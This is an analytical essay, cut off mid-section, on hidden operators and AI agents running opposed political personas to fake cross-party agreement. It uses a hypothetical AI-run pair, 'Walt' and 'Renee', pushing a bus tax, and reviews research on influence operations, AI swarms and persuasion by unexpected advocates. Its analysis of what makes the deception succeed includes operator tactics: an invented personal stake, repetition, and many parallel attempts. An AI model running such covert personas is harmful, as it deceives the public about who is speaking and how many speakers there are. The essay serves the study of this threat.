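# Opposed AI personas under one operator and the engineering of political consensus

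## One operator, opposed personas and the appearance of agreement

Opposed personas are invented identities that appear to belong to rival political camps but are all controlled by one hidden operator, which may be a person, a group or an AI system. A persona includes a history and political views as well as a username, and an account may speak under it for months. An operator can use opposed personas to stir up a quarrel, or to make it look as though people who normally disagree have independently reached the same conclusion. This manufactured appearance of agreement is called engineered consensus, though some authors call it "synthetic consensus". It is a concern because people tend to give extra weight to an argument from someone they expected to oppose it, and to a proposal that political opponents both support.

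Suppose a town will vote in November on a small sales tax to pay for more buses. A company that hopes to win the bus contract has an AI agent running two accounts in the town's discussion group. As "Walt", a conservative, the agent has spent the spring posting about gun rights and town spending, and has attacked every proposed tax. As "Renee", a progressive, it has posted about rent and unions, and its first comment on the bus tax is that sales taxes fall hardest on the poor. In September, Walt's account endorses the tax, saying that buses to the industrial park would cost less than widening the road. A week later, Renee's account endorses it too, saying that the poorest families have no car. A neighbour who has watched the two accounts argue all year might reasonably think that if they both support the tax, it is probably a good idea.

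Walt is an unexpected-position advocate, someone who argues for a position that an audience would expect them to oppose, given their interests or group. Together, the pair appear to give a cross-party endorsement, which is support from people identified with rival camps, but both promote the same company's interest. Every argument in the thread could be sound and factually accurate, and the neighbour would still be deceived about who is speaking and how many speakers there are.

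The town is invented, but covert campaigns already target disputes of this size. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) describes an operation that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming AI data centres for American families' electricity prices. The operation apparently had little effect.

### Three uses of fake accounts

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion that hides who is behind it or what they want. Many such operations depend on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. Opposed personas are one form of this behaviour, but many others work quite differently.

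The most familiar form of engineered consensus is a crowd of fake voices on one side. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) define political astroturfing in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. One of their cases is the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the country's 2012 elections. Astroturfing relies on readers judging a candidate's popularity by how many people seem to support the candidate, so it makes little difference who those people are.

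Other operators run personas on both sides of a dispute to inflame it. The standard example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Freelon and Lokot (2020), in *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, analysed about two million replies to its tweets and found that it had engaged conservatives, progressives and Black Americans as largely separate audiences, showing each one outrages by its own opponents. Language models have since taken over some of the writing. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes a China-linked network that generated posts for and against tariffs, often in the same working session. OpenAI judged that the network was probably trying to exploit existing divisions rather than promote either view. The opposed personas in such operations don't need to interact,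 because a conservative reader can get angry at liberals without ever seeing the liberal account that the same operator runs.

Walt and Renee, by contrast, converge. They are useful to the company because they start far apart and then agree at the right moment. Readers have to know, or at least hear, that both camps are on board, so the two audiences can't be kept separate as the Russian company's largely were. The operator also needs an outcome, the bus tax, and convergence serves that aim, whereas inflaming a quarrel over the tax would serve someone who wanted the town to be miserable.

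The same set of accounts can shift from one use to another. Schoch and colleagues noticed that Russian accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists and others posing as Black gun supporters both used the hashtag #OscarsSoWhite. These unlike personas agreed, but over a shared grievance, and there was no measure to pass.

### The warning about AI swarms

The best-known warning about faked agreement across party lines appeared in the journal *Science* in January 2026. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a group of 22 authors, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

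- the agents maintain persistent identities and memory;
- they coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content;
- they adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses;
- they operate with minimal human oversight;
- they can deploy across platforms.

The article contrasts this with classic coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which relies on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to inflate a post's apparent popularity until the platform's ranking algorithm picks it up. The difference matters for opposed personas because a script that can make a thousand accounts repeat a slogan can't have Walt answer a neighbour's question in May, remember the answer in September and change position in a way that fits everything the account has posted before. A paid human could do this, but the article's case is largely that AI removes the limits of human cost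 and speed.

The authors discuss convergence only briefly. They expect swarms to seed the same narrative in separate communities and like one another's posts, until "a chorus of seemingly independent voices creates a mirage of bipartisan grassroot consensus". One of them, the computer scientist Filippo Menczer, gives a more concrete example in an article republished by Stuff (2026), where he says a swarm could create the false impression that opposition to a candidate is widespread and bipartisan.

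The article is a Policy Forum piece that argues about policy and reports no experiment. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims that may materialize", chiefly where platforms reward coordinated messages of uncertain origin. The paragraph about the mirage cites no study. A few lines later, they warn that swarms could also feed each community its own version of reality and so make agreement across social divides harder to reach. Both could happen, since different operators want different things. The article therefore describes a capability and does not predict that operators will use it to fake agreement.

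The *Science* article mainly concerns how people adjust to what large numbers of their peers seem to think. Another co-author, Andrea Baronchelli, said in a statement published by City St George's, University of London, that the piece concerns a shift "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms". In the bus-tax thread, though, two accounts were enough to influence the neighbour because they seemed to be on opposing political sides. The article doesn't separate the effect of a large crowd from that of a politically mixed one, and evidence for the first isn't automatically evidence for the second.

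Opposed personas therefore don't require a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the risks in Africa with some of the same authors, describes four levels of AI use. At the first, people use AI to write or translate political messages. At the second, coordinated synthetic personas keep distinct identities but take most of their direction from humans. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision. The fourth, still speculative, consists of swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. Walt and Renee could operate at the second level, with someone at the bus company deciding when each account comes round.

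The paper reports no clear evidence, as of October 2026, of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. A month earlier, The Jerusalem Post summarised a New York Times investigation in which US officials described AI agents handling every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can do all the work while a human still sets the aim. The dispute over full autonomy matters little for opposed personas.

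### What has to hold for the deception to work

For a pair like Walt and Renee to change anything, six things have to be true together.

1. Readers believe that each persona is a real partisan of the camp it claims.
2. The agreement between them comes as a surprise.
3. Readers take them for separate people who made up their minds separately.
4. Enough people see the agreement, or the few who matter do.
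5. Opinion moves, or a decision does.
6. The operator's control stays secret for as long as the effect has to last.

All six conditions are less likely to hold together than it seems. The chance that they all hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each had a 70% chance of holding given the earlier ones, all six would hold about 12% of the time (0.7 to the sixth power). At 90% each, the figure would be 53%. These numbers are illustrative, and most of the conditions can hold partially, but they show why a demonstration that AI can do one of these things well, such as writing a convincing conservative, tells us little about the rest. They also show why cheap repetition matters, since an operator who can try in five hundred towns doesn't need good odds in any one of them.

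The first two conditions are in tension. The more committed a conservative Walt appears to be, the more surprising his support for a tax. But past some point, the simpler explanation for readers is that Walt was never much of a conservative or has his own reasons for wanting the buses. Surprise also depends on the issue. Many local questions don't divide people by party, so agreement on them between a conservative and a progressive isn't surprising.

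Agreement is valuable as evidence when people reach it independently. The "wisdom of crowds", the finding that a crowd's pooled judgement can beat an expert's, depends on the members judging separately. Gary Marcus, another co-author of the *Science* paper, argues in his newsletter post *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that one operator speaking through thousands of personas destroys this independence while still looking like a crowd. Each account may add more to the illusion when the personas are politically opposed. Two conservatives who agree might have heard the same radio show, but a conservative and a progressive who agree seem to have no common source, which hides the fact that one operator controls both.

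Older operations had poor reach. Schroeder and colleagues, in *Science*, note that 1% of users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Convergence is harder still, because the same reader has to learn about both sides. Freelon and Lokot found that nearly 70% of the replies involving the left-wing or Black communities around the Russian accounts stayed inside those communities, so a progressive persona talking there would have reached few conservatives. A town discussion group is a much better setting because people on both sides already read the same posts, which is one reason to take small local disputes more seriously than their stakes would suggest. Real residents can also spread news of the agreement by telling others that even the anti-tax crowd is in favour.

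Under the second of the fifth condition's two branches, an operator can change a decision without changing anyone's mind about the merits, if the people who decide come to believe that public opinion has already shifted. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, made this argument in an interview for *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). His team followed 11 false stories that a Russian campaign had planted about President Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases. The stories contained words such as "Cartier" that nobody had previously used in connection with Zelenskyy, so the researchers could measure how much of the conversation on X came from each story. On average, a story made up about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

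That is a large share of the talk, but it doesn't show whether any policymaker acted differently. The campaign also worked through paid influencers and didn't pretend that rivals agreed. As for public opinion, DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on opinion as an open question. The bus company may find it quicker to influence the town council than the public. Three members who think both camps want the tax could put it on the ballot before most residents have heard of it.

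The operator needs secrecy only until it has what it wants. If someone exposes Walt and Renee in October, the tax probably loses, and neighbours will start to wonder about its genuine supporters too. Exposure in December would come too late to stop the purchase, because the buses would already be on order. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a few operators might even welcome discovery, because proof of manipulation can spread as much confusion as the manipulation did. That would help an operator who wants general distrust, but not the bus company, whose whole return depends on people continuing to believe that two neighbours who agreed on nothing else agreed on the tax.

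## Why an advocate who takes an unexpected position can be believed

A neighbour who reads Walt's endorsement of the bus tax first has to work out why Walt, of all people, would endorse it. In the 1960s and 1970s, social psychologists proposed that people often judge a message by first working out why the speaker gave it. Psychologists call this "attribution", and the attribution account of persuasion is their main explanation of why an advocate who takes an unexpected position can convince people when a predictable advocate doesn't.

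### How listeners explain a message

According to Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, an audience usually knows something about a speaker beforehand, such as their job, their politics or who they are talking to, and uses it to guess what they will argue. After hearing the message, the audience looks for its cause, which might be the speaker's background, pressure from the situation or the facts themselves.

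Suppose a factory owner says the factory's waste is harmless. The owner's profits would explain the statement whether or not it was true, so listeners are less likely to conclude that the facts led the owner to make it. The psychologist Harold Kelley called this discounting. If the owner instead says the waste is poisoning the river, listeners infer that the facts were strong enough to overcome a motive for denying them. Kelley called this augmentation. The political scientist Randall Calvert later used similar reasoning in a formal model of biased advisers.

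Wood distinguishes a speaker with a knowledge bias, who honestly reports a slanted view, from one with a reporting bias, who knows better but says something else, perhaps to please the audience. Walt's neighbours would expect a knowledge bias from him, because a man who has fought every tax for years probably views the next one unfavourably. The bus company's control of the account is closer to a reporting bias, since the posts would praise the buses whatever the facts were. Walt's conservative history counters the suspicion of a knowledge bias but not of a reporting bias, so it helps the company only because nobody has thought to suspect the latter.

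Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, also explain how trust can reduce scrutiny. People want their opinions to be correct, but checking arguments takes effort, so they can accept a conclusion without checking if the speaker seems trustworthy. The researchers therefore predict that when speakers argue against their own interest, listeners trust them more and scrutinize their arguments less. The drop in scrutiny would be more useful to a deceiver than the gain in trust, because poor arguments would then persuade nearly as well as good ones.

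### The early experiments

In the earliest of the well-known experiments, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had a criminal argue for stronger law enforcement. *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, reports that the criminal was persuasive. Although he was a "low prestige communicator", in the words of the paper's title, his argument was convincing because criminals have an obvious reason to want weaker enforcement.

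Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested the reasoning behind such effects with a story similar to the bus tax. In Wood's account, students read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The researchers wrote the description so that students would start out neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some students were told that he had past ties to either industrial or environmental interests. Others were told that his audience was either company workers, or environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

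Students thought the lawyer with the environmentalist past was sincere but slanted, and he persuaded them less than the lawyer with the industrial past. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, students thought him insincere, and that speech persuaded them less too. If the account is right, listeners should also say that the facts influenced an unexpected speaker more than an expected one, but the researchers found no such difference when they asked about "facts". Wood found it in her own study after changing the wording to "factual evidence", and she attributed the earlier failure to the phrasing.

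*Source Attributions and Persuasion* (Priester and Petty, 1995) is the main test of the prediction about scrutiny. In a preliminary study, honesty was associated more than any other speaker trait with the expectation of an accurate message. Three experiments then varied how honest the speaker seemed, either by describing past behaviour or by having the speaker take an expected or unexpected position. The third also varied the quality of the arguments, which is a standard way to detect scrutiny because close readers should find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, while skimmers may not notice the difference.

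People did scrutinize honest-seeming speakers less, but only if they scored low on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored high checked the arguments regardless of who was speaking. So the dangerous version of the effect, where the audience stops checking, applies to at most part of an audience.

### Breaking with a group

Petty and colleagues noticed that in all the earlier experiments of this kind, the surprising speaker gave up something personal, such as votes. So their first experiment separated that case from one where the speaker surprised people by going against the interest of a group.

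Sixty-six students at Ohio State University read a short description of "Bill Johnston", a Black student whose parents had not attended his university. They then read the opening paragraph of an essay he had supposedly written about a scholarship scheme. In one version, Bill was a finalist for a single scholarship and argued either that he deserved it or that another finalist did. In the other, the scholarships would all go to one group, and Bill argued for either minority students or the children of alumni. The paragraph gave his position without reasons, so students had only the position to judge him by. They rated how trustworthy, sincere and honest he was on scales from -3 to +3.

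Bill scored 1.86 when he gave up the scholarship to David Matthews and 0.83 when he claimed it for himself. He scored 0.87 when he argued against his group and 1.36 when he argued for it. The second difference is the opposite of what the attribution account predicts, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance. Surprise can't explain why the individual and group results differ, because students were clearly surprised in both cases, and surprise rose, if anything, more for the group (from -1.26 to 1.56) than for the individual (from 0.49 to 2.13).

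When asked why Bill had written the essay, 39% of the students who saw him give up the scholarship called him selfless or something similar. Among those who read about groups, nobody mentioned selfishness or selflessness, and students used far fewer words for personality traits of any kind. These answers suggest that students could easily explain why a man would give money to a rival, but found it harder to explain why he would argue that other people's children should have it ahead of people like himself. Students who couldn't explain his behaviour had no reason to credit him with unusual honesty.

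With 66 students spread over four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in trust. The surprising essay also always favoured the children of alumni, which students might have found an odd choice whoever was writing. The researchers fixed this problem in a follow-up with 48 people by adding an essay in which a White child of alumni argued for minority students. Average trust was 1.42 for writers who broke with their group and 1.38 for those who didn't. This is better evidence than the first result that breaking with a group adds little trust, though the sample was even smaller.

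In the second experiment, 288 students read a full article arguing that either minority students or children of alumni should get free tuition in return for working for their university. Half the articles gave strong arguments, such as that the savings would pay for outstanding professors, and half gave weak ones, such as that the savings would buy paint and shrubbery. Students then rated the programme from 1 to 9.

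| Readers and arguments | Writer favours own group | Writer favours the other group |
|---|---|---|
| All readers, strong arguments | 5.04 | 5.94 |
| All readers, weak arguments | 4.83 | 4.65 |
| Low need for cognition, strong | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Low need for cognition, weak | 5.35 | 4.45 |
| High need for cognition, strong | 5.08 | 5.80 |
| High need for cognition, weak | 4.32 | 4.84 |

When the writer spoke for his own group, the quality of his arguments made almost no difference overall (5.04 against 4.83). When he spoke for the other group, it made a difference of 1.29 points, which means that students were reading more carefully. The change came from students who don't especially enjoy thinking, the same kind of people who had relaxed their scrutiny of honest-seeming speakers in Priester and Petty's experiments. Among these students, speaking for the other group gained the writer about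 a point when his arguments were strong and lost him nearly as much when they were weak.

The comparison between the two kinds of surprise is less secure than either result. Petty and colleagues didn't measure scrutiny for personal and group interest in the same study, so the claim that arguing against personal interest lowers scrutiny while arguing against group interest raises it rests on comparing experiments with different materials. They also didn't measure surprise in the second experiment, where it is supposed to explain the result. The topic was a tuition scheme at someone else's university, which gave students little reason to read closely. Residents who will pay the bus tax may study the arguments anyway, in which case Walt's change of side would add less scrutiny.

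An unplanned result also bears on pairs of personas. A Black writer won more support for his position when he argued for the children of alumni (5.62) than when he argued for minorities (4.75), but a White child of alumni gained nothing by arguing for minorities. The researchers suspected that their White participants paid more attention to what the Black writer favoured. Whatever the reason, two surprising endorsements may not be equally persuasive, and a town might be struck by Walt's support for the tax but take Renee's for granted.

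### Attention without extra trust

Walt resembles the Bill who argued against his group more than the Bill who gave up a scholarship. He breaks with what people expect of conservatives, but readers can't see him lose anything. He isn't running for office or competing for money, and the sales tax would cost him no more than anyone else who shops in town. Politicians who break with their party, as a Republican did in Adam Berinsky's study of rumours about US health care, may lose votes, so evidence about them can't simply be applied to an anonymous account. If Petty and colleagues are right, Walt's endorsement gets people to read his reasons without making them think he is more honest.

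That effect is weaker than the classic experiments suggest, but it could still be enough. Bill's ratings were above the midpoint of the scale in every condition, so students gave him moderate trust before he did anything to earn it. If readers trust a persona as much as they would any stranger, and read it more carefully, it will do well if its arguments are good. The argument that buses to the industrial park would cost less than a wider road might survive that reading, but an operator with a bad case would do better to attract less attention.

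One reason for caution about this conclusion is that the groups in these experiments were unlike political camps. Petty and colleagues deliberately chose groups that nobody can join or leave, whereas people choose their politics. People can also infer someone's opinions, as well as their interests, from a political label. Wood's own experiment is closer to Walt's case because her speaker had an ideology but no personal stake.

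Wood gave 288 female undergraduates transcripts of two interviews with a student called "Jim H." In the first, Jim either strongly supported or strongly opposed unlimited freedom of speech, and his views on abortion and his church fitted that position. In the second, supposedly recorded three weeks later, he said whether the campus should restrict pornography, and always took the side that the reader opposed. His answer was consistent with his earlier views for some readers and contradicted them for others. A control group read only the second interview, so they knew nothing about his politics.

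Readers rated Jim as less biased and more objective when he went against his earlier views than when he followed them, and they thought factual evidence had influenced him more. They didn't rate him as more sincere. This fits what Petty and colleagues found, because "sincere" and "honest" were two of the three ratings in their measure of trust. Neither study found that breaking with a camp makes a speaker look more honest, but Wood's found that it can make a speaker look less biased. That may be most of what the company needs from Walt, whose neighbours have much more reason to suspect him of bias about taxes than of lying.

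The benefit looks smaller when compared with the control group. Readers found the surprising Jim about as objective as the Jim whose politics they didn't know, and only marginally less biased. The difference in objectivity came mainly from the predictable Jim's low rating. A long conservative history may therefore do little more than make Walt as credible as a neighbour who never talks politics. Wood's readers did, however, give the evidence more credit when Jim surprised them than when they knew nothing about him. The history is also useful in a pair like Walt and Renee, because an apolitical neighbour can't be one side of an agreement between rivals.

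Wood's evidence on persuasion is poor. The effect on opinions was only marginally significant, and neither version of Jim moved opinions measurably more than the unknown speaker did. The thesis is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Readers moved further towards the predictable Jim according to the results section, but further towards the surprising one according to the discussion. The second account fits the rest of the analysis better, so the first may be a slip, but the result is unreliable either way. Wood observed that the effect was large on how readers explained Jim's position, smaller on how biased he seemed, and smaller again on their opinions.

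The two studies also disagree about whether people examine a surprising advocate's arguments more or less closely. Readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was surprising, and Wood concluded that they had relied on his apparent lack of bias instead. Eagly and Chaiken (1975) had found the best recall for surprising speakers. Wood attributed the difference to the topics, because the earlier study used ones that mattered to students, such as the job market they would face, whereas hers didn't much interest her readers. Recall is a rough measure, because people can weigh an argument properly and then forget it. Varying argument quality is a better method, which is a reason to give more weight to the finding that a break with one's group makes people read more closely.

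### Inventing something to lose

However, the operator can give Walt a personal stake. Walt could mention for months that he sells used cars, then add to his endorsement that he will lose customers to the buses. He would then be arguing against his own interest as well as his group's, and according to the attribution explanation, his neighbours should trust him more and check his arguments less.

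Some of the evidence supports this. Bill Johnston was also fictional, and a few written lines about a scholarship raised his trust rating by a full point. But the students learned about Bill's stake from the researchers and had no reason to doubt it, while Walt's neighbours would have only Walt's word. The operator loses nothing by having Walt say that the buses will hurt his business, so a dishonest speaker could say it as easily as an honest one. And in a small town where everyone reads the same discussion group, somebody may notice that Walt's car lot doesn't exist.

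Research on people who announce that they have changed their minds gives another reason for doubt. *Conversion messages and attitude change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a sample of the US population, using statements by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who went from opposing genetically modified crops to championing them. In one version he only argued for the crops, in another he mentioned that he had changed his mind, and in a third he explained how that had happened. Converting publicly could risk his standing with old allies, and the researchers wanted to know whether audiences believed him more because of it.

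Lyons and colleagues found that the conversion messages changed attitudes because people thought the arguments were stronger, not because they thought Lynas was more credible. Lyons, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, attributed the advantage to the two-sided form, in which a speaker presents his old beliefs and then refutes them. If a real activist with a documented past gains little credibility by breaking with his side, an anonymous car dealer probably gains less. But the finding is still worrying, because even a speaker with no past can copy the form of a two-sided argument.

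A later study, *Re-Routing Persuasion* by Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, tested conversion messages on a more resistant audience, American adults who said they were unvaccinated. It compared conversion messages about COVID-19 vaccines with one-sided ones. The conversion messages improved attitudes to vaccination but did not directly reduce resistance to getting vaccinated. In a University of Kansas summary, *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, the researchers suggest that readers first recognised someone like themselves, then questioned their own judgement and examined the arguments more closely. Like the second experiment by Petty and colleagues, this points to more scrutiny. It also suggests that people may think better of the bus tax without being willing to vote for it.

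None of these experiments tested a personal sacrifice that an anonymous speaker only claims to have made. In the studies that found a strong effect on trust, researchers vouched for what the speaker had at stake, and in the study of Lynas the conversion was real. An invented sacrifice might raise trust somewhat, especially among readers who don't check, but there is no good reason to expect it to raise trust as much as Bill's giving up his scholarship did.

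### Readers who see a traitor

Petty and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why average trust ratings hardly moved, and it has further consequences for Walt. They argue that people value loyalty, so someone who goes against their own group's interest can seem both admirably unbiased and disloyal. These reactions push trust in opposite directions and may cancel out. Similarly, someone who speaks up for their own group might seem biased to some people and loyal to others. However, the researchers didn't measure perceived disloyalty, and readers who were merely puzzled would have produced the same averages.

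Their participants were also unlikely to feel betrayed, because the researchers left out minority students and children of alumni, who stood to gain or lose from the schemes. In the town discussion group, many of the people who have followed Walt all year are conservatives who agreed with him. His endorsement may look brave to progressives and to residents who don't follow politics, but these conservatives, who were supposed to find him most convincing, may see it as desertion. If so, the tax could gain support among people already inclined towards it and gain little on the right, even though the pair makes it seem that conservatives now support it.

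Open anger from real conservatives would also let other neighbours see Walt losing friends and being insulted, which is more convincing than hearing about it only from him. The company would lose nothing, since a persona has no real friendships, but the anger would give hostile readers a motive to go back through Walt's posts and ask what changed his mind.

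## What cross-party messengers have changed in surveys and field trials

Bill Johnston and Jim H. were invented students, and the people who judged them had little at stake. Political scientists and economists have tested unexpected messengers in disputes that people already cared about, using real senators, presidents and newspapers. Most measured opinions, but one team counted vaccinations and another tracked how people planned to vote. The effects they found are smaller and less certain than the idea's reputation suggests.

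### The Republican who denied the death panels

In 2009, opponents of Barack Obama's health care bill spread a false story that officials on "death panels" would decide whether sick and elderly people deserved care. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) tested several ways of correcting it.

The main experiment took place online in May 2010, two months after the bill became law, with 1,701 American adults. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read a news story containing the rumour. Some read only that. Others also read a rebuttal from the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. Two further groups read the same rebuttal plus a quote dismissing the rumour, from either John Isakson, a Republican senator, or Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman. Both politicians had helped draft the provision that gave rise to the rumour. Participants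 then said whether they thought the law required elderly patients to discuss options such as euthanasia with officials.

After the Republican's correction, 58% rejected the rumour, compared with 50% of the control group (p = 0.029). But the Republican's readers had also seen the rebuttal from the two associations, so this difference can't show that his party mattered. The comparison between Isakson and Blumenauer isolates the effect of party, and its p-value was 0.599. If the speaker's party made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time.

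Berinsky gave more weight to the 876 people who passed two attention checks, because anyone skimming the story could miss who spoke at the end. Cooperman, in *How to Handle Rumors*, sets out their answers:

| Attentive readers | Control | Rumour only | Associations' rebuttal | Rebuttal plus Republican | Rebuttal plus Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the rumour | 57% | 46% | 60% | 69% | 60% |
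| Accept it | 12% | 17% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| Not sure | 31% | 36% | 26% | 16% | 24% |
| Support the health law | 51% | 42% | 46% | 48% | 37% |

The Republican now leads the Democrat by nine points, but the difference still isn't significant (p = 0.147). With roughly 175 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about ten points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from zero to nearly twenty points. The Republican also seems to have won over unsure people, since the share who accepted the rumour was no lower than in the control group.

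Support for the law is better evidence that party mattered, because it was 48% after the Republican's quote and 37% after the Democrat's, a significant gap (p = 0.027). However, the gap comes mainly from a drop after the Democrat's quote, and support after the Republican's quote was still slightly below the control group's. The drop is also odd, because it didn't occur among Republicans, who had the most obvious reason to react against a Democrat. Cooperman also lists the six-point gap between the Republican correction and the rumour alone as significant. That appears to repeat an error in a note to one of Berinsky's tables, since his text says the gap isn't significant, and six points couldn't be significant with groups this small.

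About a week later, Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive participants again. Rejection of the rumour had fallen by about ten points among those who had read the Republican's correction, and the groups no longer differed significantly. In a second experiment that autumn, with 1,000 people, the Republican's correction raised rejection from 48% to 60%, but the difference was no longer significant a month later. That experiment had no Democratic correction, so it can't show whether the messenger's party mattered.

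Isakson's correction did best among attentive readers of both parties and was still ahead after a week, so it is fair to rank unlikely sources first, as summaries of this work often do. But Berinsky didn't establish that a Republican corrects this rumour better than a Democrat does. It is safer to conclude that a correction helps for a few days whoever gives it, and may help more from a Republican if people read closely. Berinsky points out that a real rumour during a real controversy is a hard test, which probably made the effects smaller. A contested tax vote would also be a hard test.

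The effect of repeating a claim may last longer than the effect of a surprising messenger. In the second experiment, some participants answered questions that made them read the rumour again. Among those who had seen no correction, this lowered the share who rejected it from 54% to 42% (p = 0.06), and the gap was about as large a month later. If the same is true of the bus tax, Walt and Renee might achieve more by repeating one memorable claim than by agreeing once.

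Berinsky also found that real messengers of this kind are scarce. Of 52 evening news stories about death panels on five American networks, 10% included a correction from a Republican and 30% included one from a Democrat. An operator who invents a dissenting conservative is supplying a kind of messenger that rarely appears in the news.

### Trump's vaccine advertisement

The largest field trial is reported in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). In October 2021, the researchers spent just under $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second advertisement in which Donald Trump recommended COVID-19 vaccines on Fox News. Most unvaccinated American adults were Republicans by then, and Trump had done little to publicize his support for the vaccines since leaving office. The researchers randomly assigned counties with low vaccination rates to get the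 advertisement or not, then compared official counts of first doses in 1,014 treated counties and 1,018 untreated ones.

The researchers estimated that the campaign added 103 vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. The standard error was 79, so the estimate is very imprecise. The p-value of 0.097 comes from a one-tailed test, which tests only for an increase, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.19. When the researchers measured vaccination rates and weighted counties by population, the result wasn't significant even at the 10% level. The main analysis also adjusts for faster growth in larger counties. In an earlier version of the paper, Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues (2022) say they saw the need for this adjustment only after the campaign had ended.

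The estimate is also surprisingly large. The advertisement reached about six million people, so roughly one viewer in sixty would have got vaccinated because of a video they could skip after five seconds. The same early version cites a review of 40 field experiments on campaign advertising that estimated an average persuasive effect of zero.

Even if the effect is real, surprise may not have caused it. In the researchers' survey from August and September 2021, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's advice and 11% for the scientific community's. So for many viewers, Trump was both an unexpected advocate and the adviser they trusted most. Some may have got vaccinated simply because he told them to. To separate loyalty from surprise, the researchers would have needed another advertisement with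 a trusted but predictable speaker, or with a surprising one whom viewers didn't know.

The advertisement seemed to work better in counties where Trump had won less than about 69% of the vote than in those where he had won more, which counts against a simple loyalty explanation. But these are county averages, and the people who responded in the less pro-Trump counties could still have been his supporters.

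### Endorsements and arguments

Larsen and colleagues used a one-tailed test partly because they saw no reason to think the advertisement could reduce vaccinations. Later survey experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, report ten experiments with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they described a safe, free and effective one and told some respondents who its endorsers were. Trump's endorsement reduced the share who said they would probably get it by 9.2 percentage points on average. It made Democrats less willing to get the vaccine and strong Republicans somewhat more willing.

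Trump's support wasn't surprising at that point, because his own government was paying to develop the vaccines. The experiment is therefore better evidence about his fame than about unexpected advocacy. In spring 2021, endorsements by Democrats also reduced intentions to get vaccinated among people who were still unvaccinated, by 9.7 points for Joe Biden and 10.9 for Barack Obama. Unvaccinated Democrats responded badly too. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that these Democrats may have had weak ties to their party, or that any endorsement made people wonder what was wrong with the vaccine.

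Plain information did better. When the researchers told vaccinated people about an expected winter surge and the protection from boosters, the share who intended to get a booster rose by more than eight points, with similar increases in both parties. Some of the other information had no effect, but none clearly divided people by party. All of these results concern what people said they would do.

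Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether arguments still persuade partisans when their own leader disagrees. The survey experiment covered 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Partisans read arguments and evidence, and some also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked just as well when a leader opposed them. Rand concludes that people treated the argument and the leader's position as separate pieces of evidence. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reproduced the main results, which held up under further checks. The experiment presented the leaders' positions without the talking points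 that partisan media usually add, so a party's full campaign might be harder to argue against.

Conservatives who know that their party opposes the tax could still find the case for cheaper buses persuasive. But if the argument works on its own, any resident could make it, and Walt's conservative history helps the bus company only to the extent that it makes the argument more persuasive.

### When an outlet breaks with its readers' expectations

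Newspapers are a useful comparison because they build reputations over many years and occasionally go against them. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) first modeled how a sensible voter should react to newspaper endorsements, then studied endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections.

In the model, a newspaper gets imperfect information about which candidate is better. It endorses the Democrat only if that information clears a bar, p, and the bar is higher for papers further to the right. Readers know how high the bar is, but they see only the endorsement. After an endorsement of the Democrat, their estimate of how much better the Democrat is than the Republican rises by

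ρ × φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

and after an endorsement of the Republican, it falls by

ρ × φ(p) / Φ(p).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at p, and Φ, the area under the curve to the left of p, is the chance that the newspaper endorses the Republican. The multiplier ρ is larger when readers are less certain and when the newspaper is better informed.

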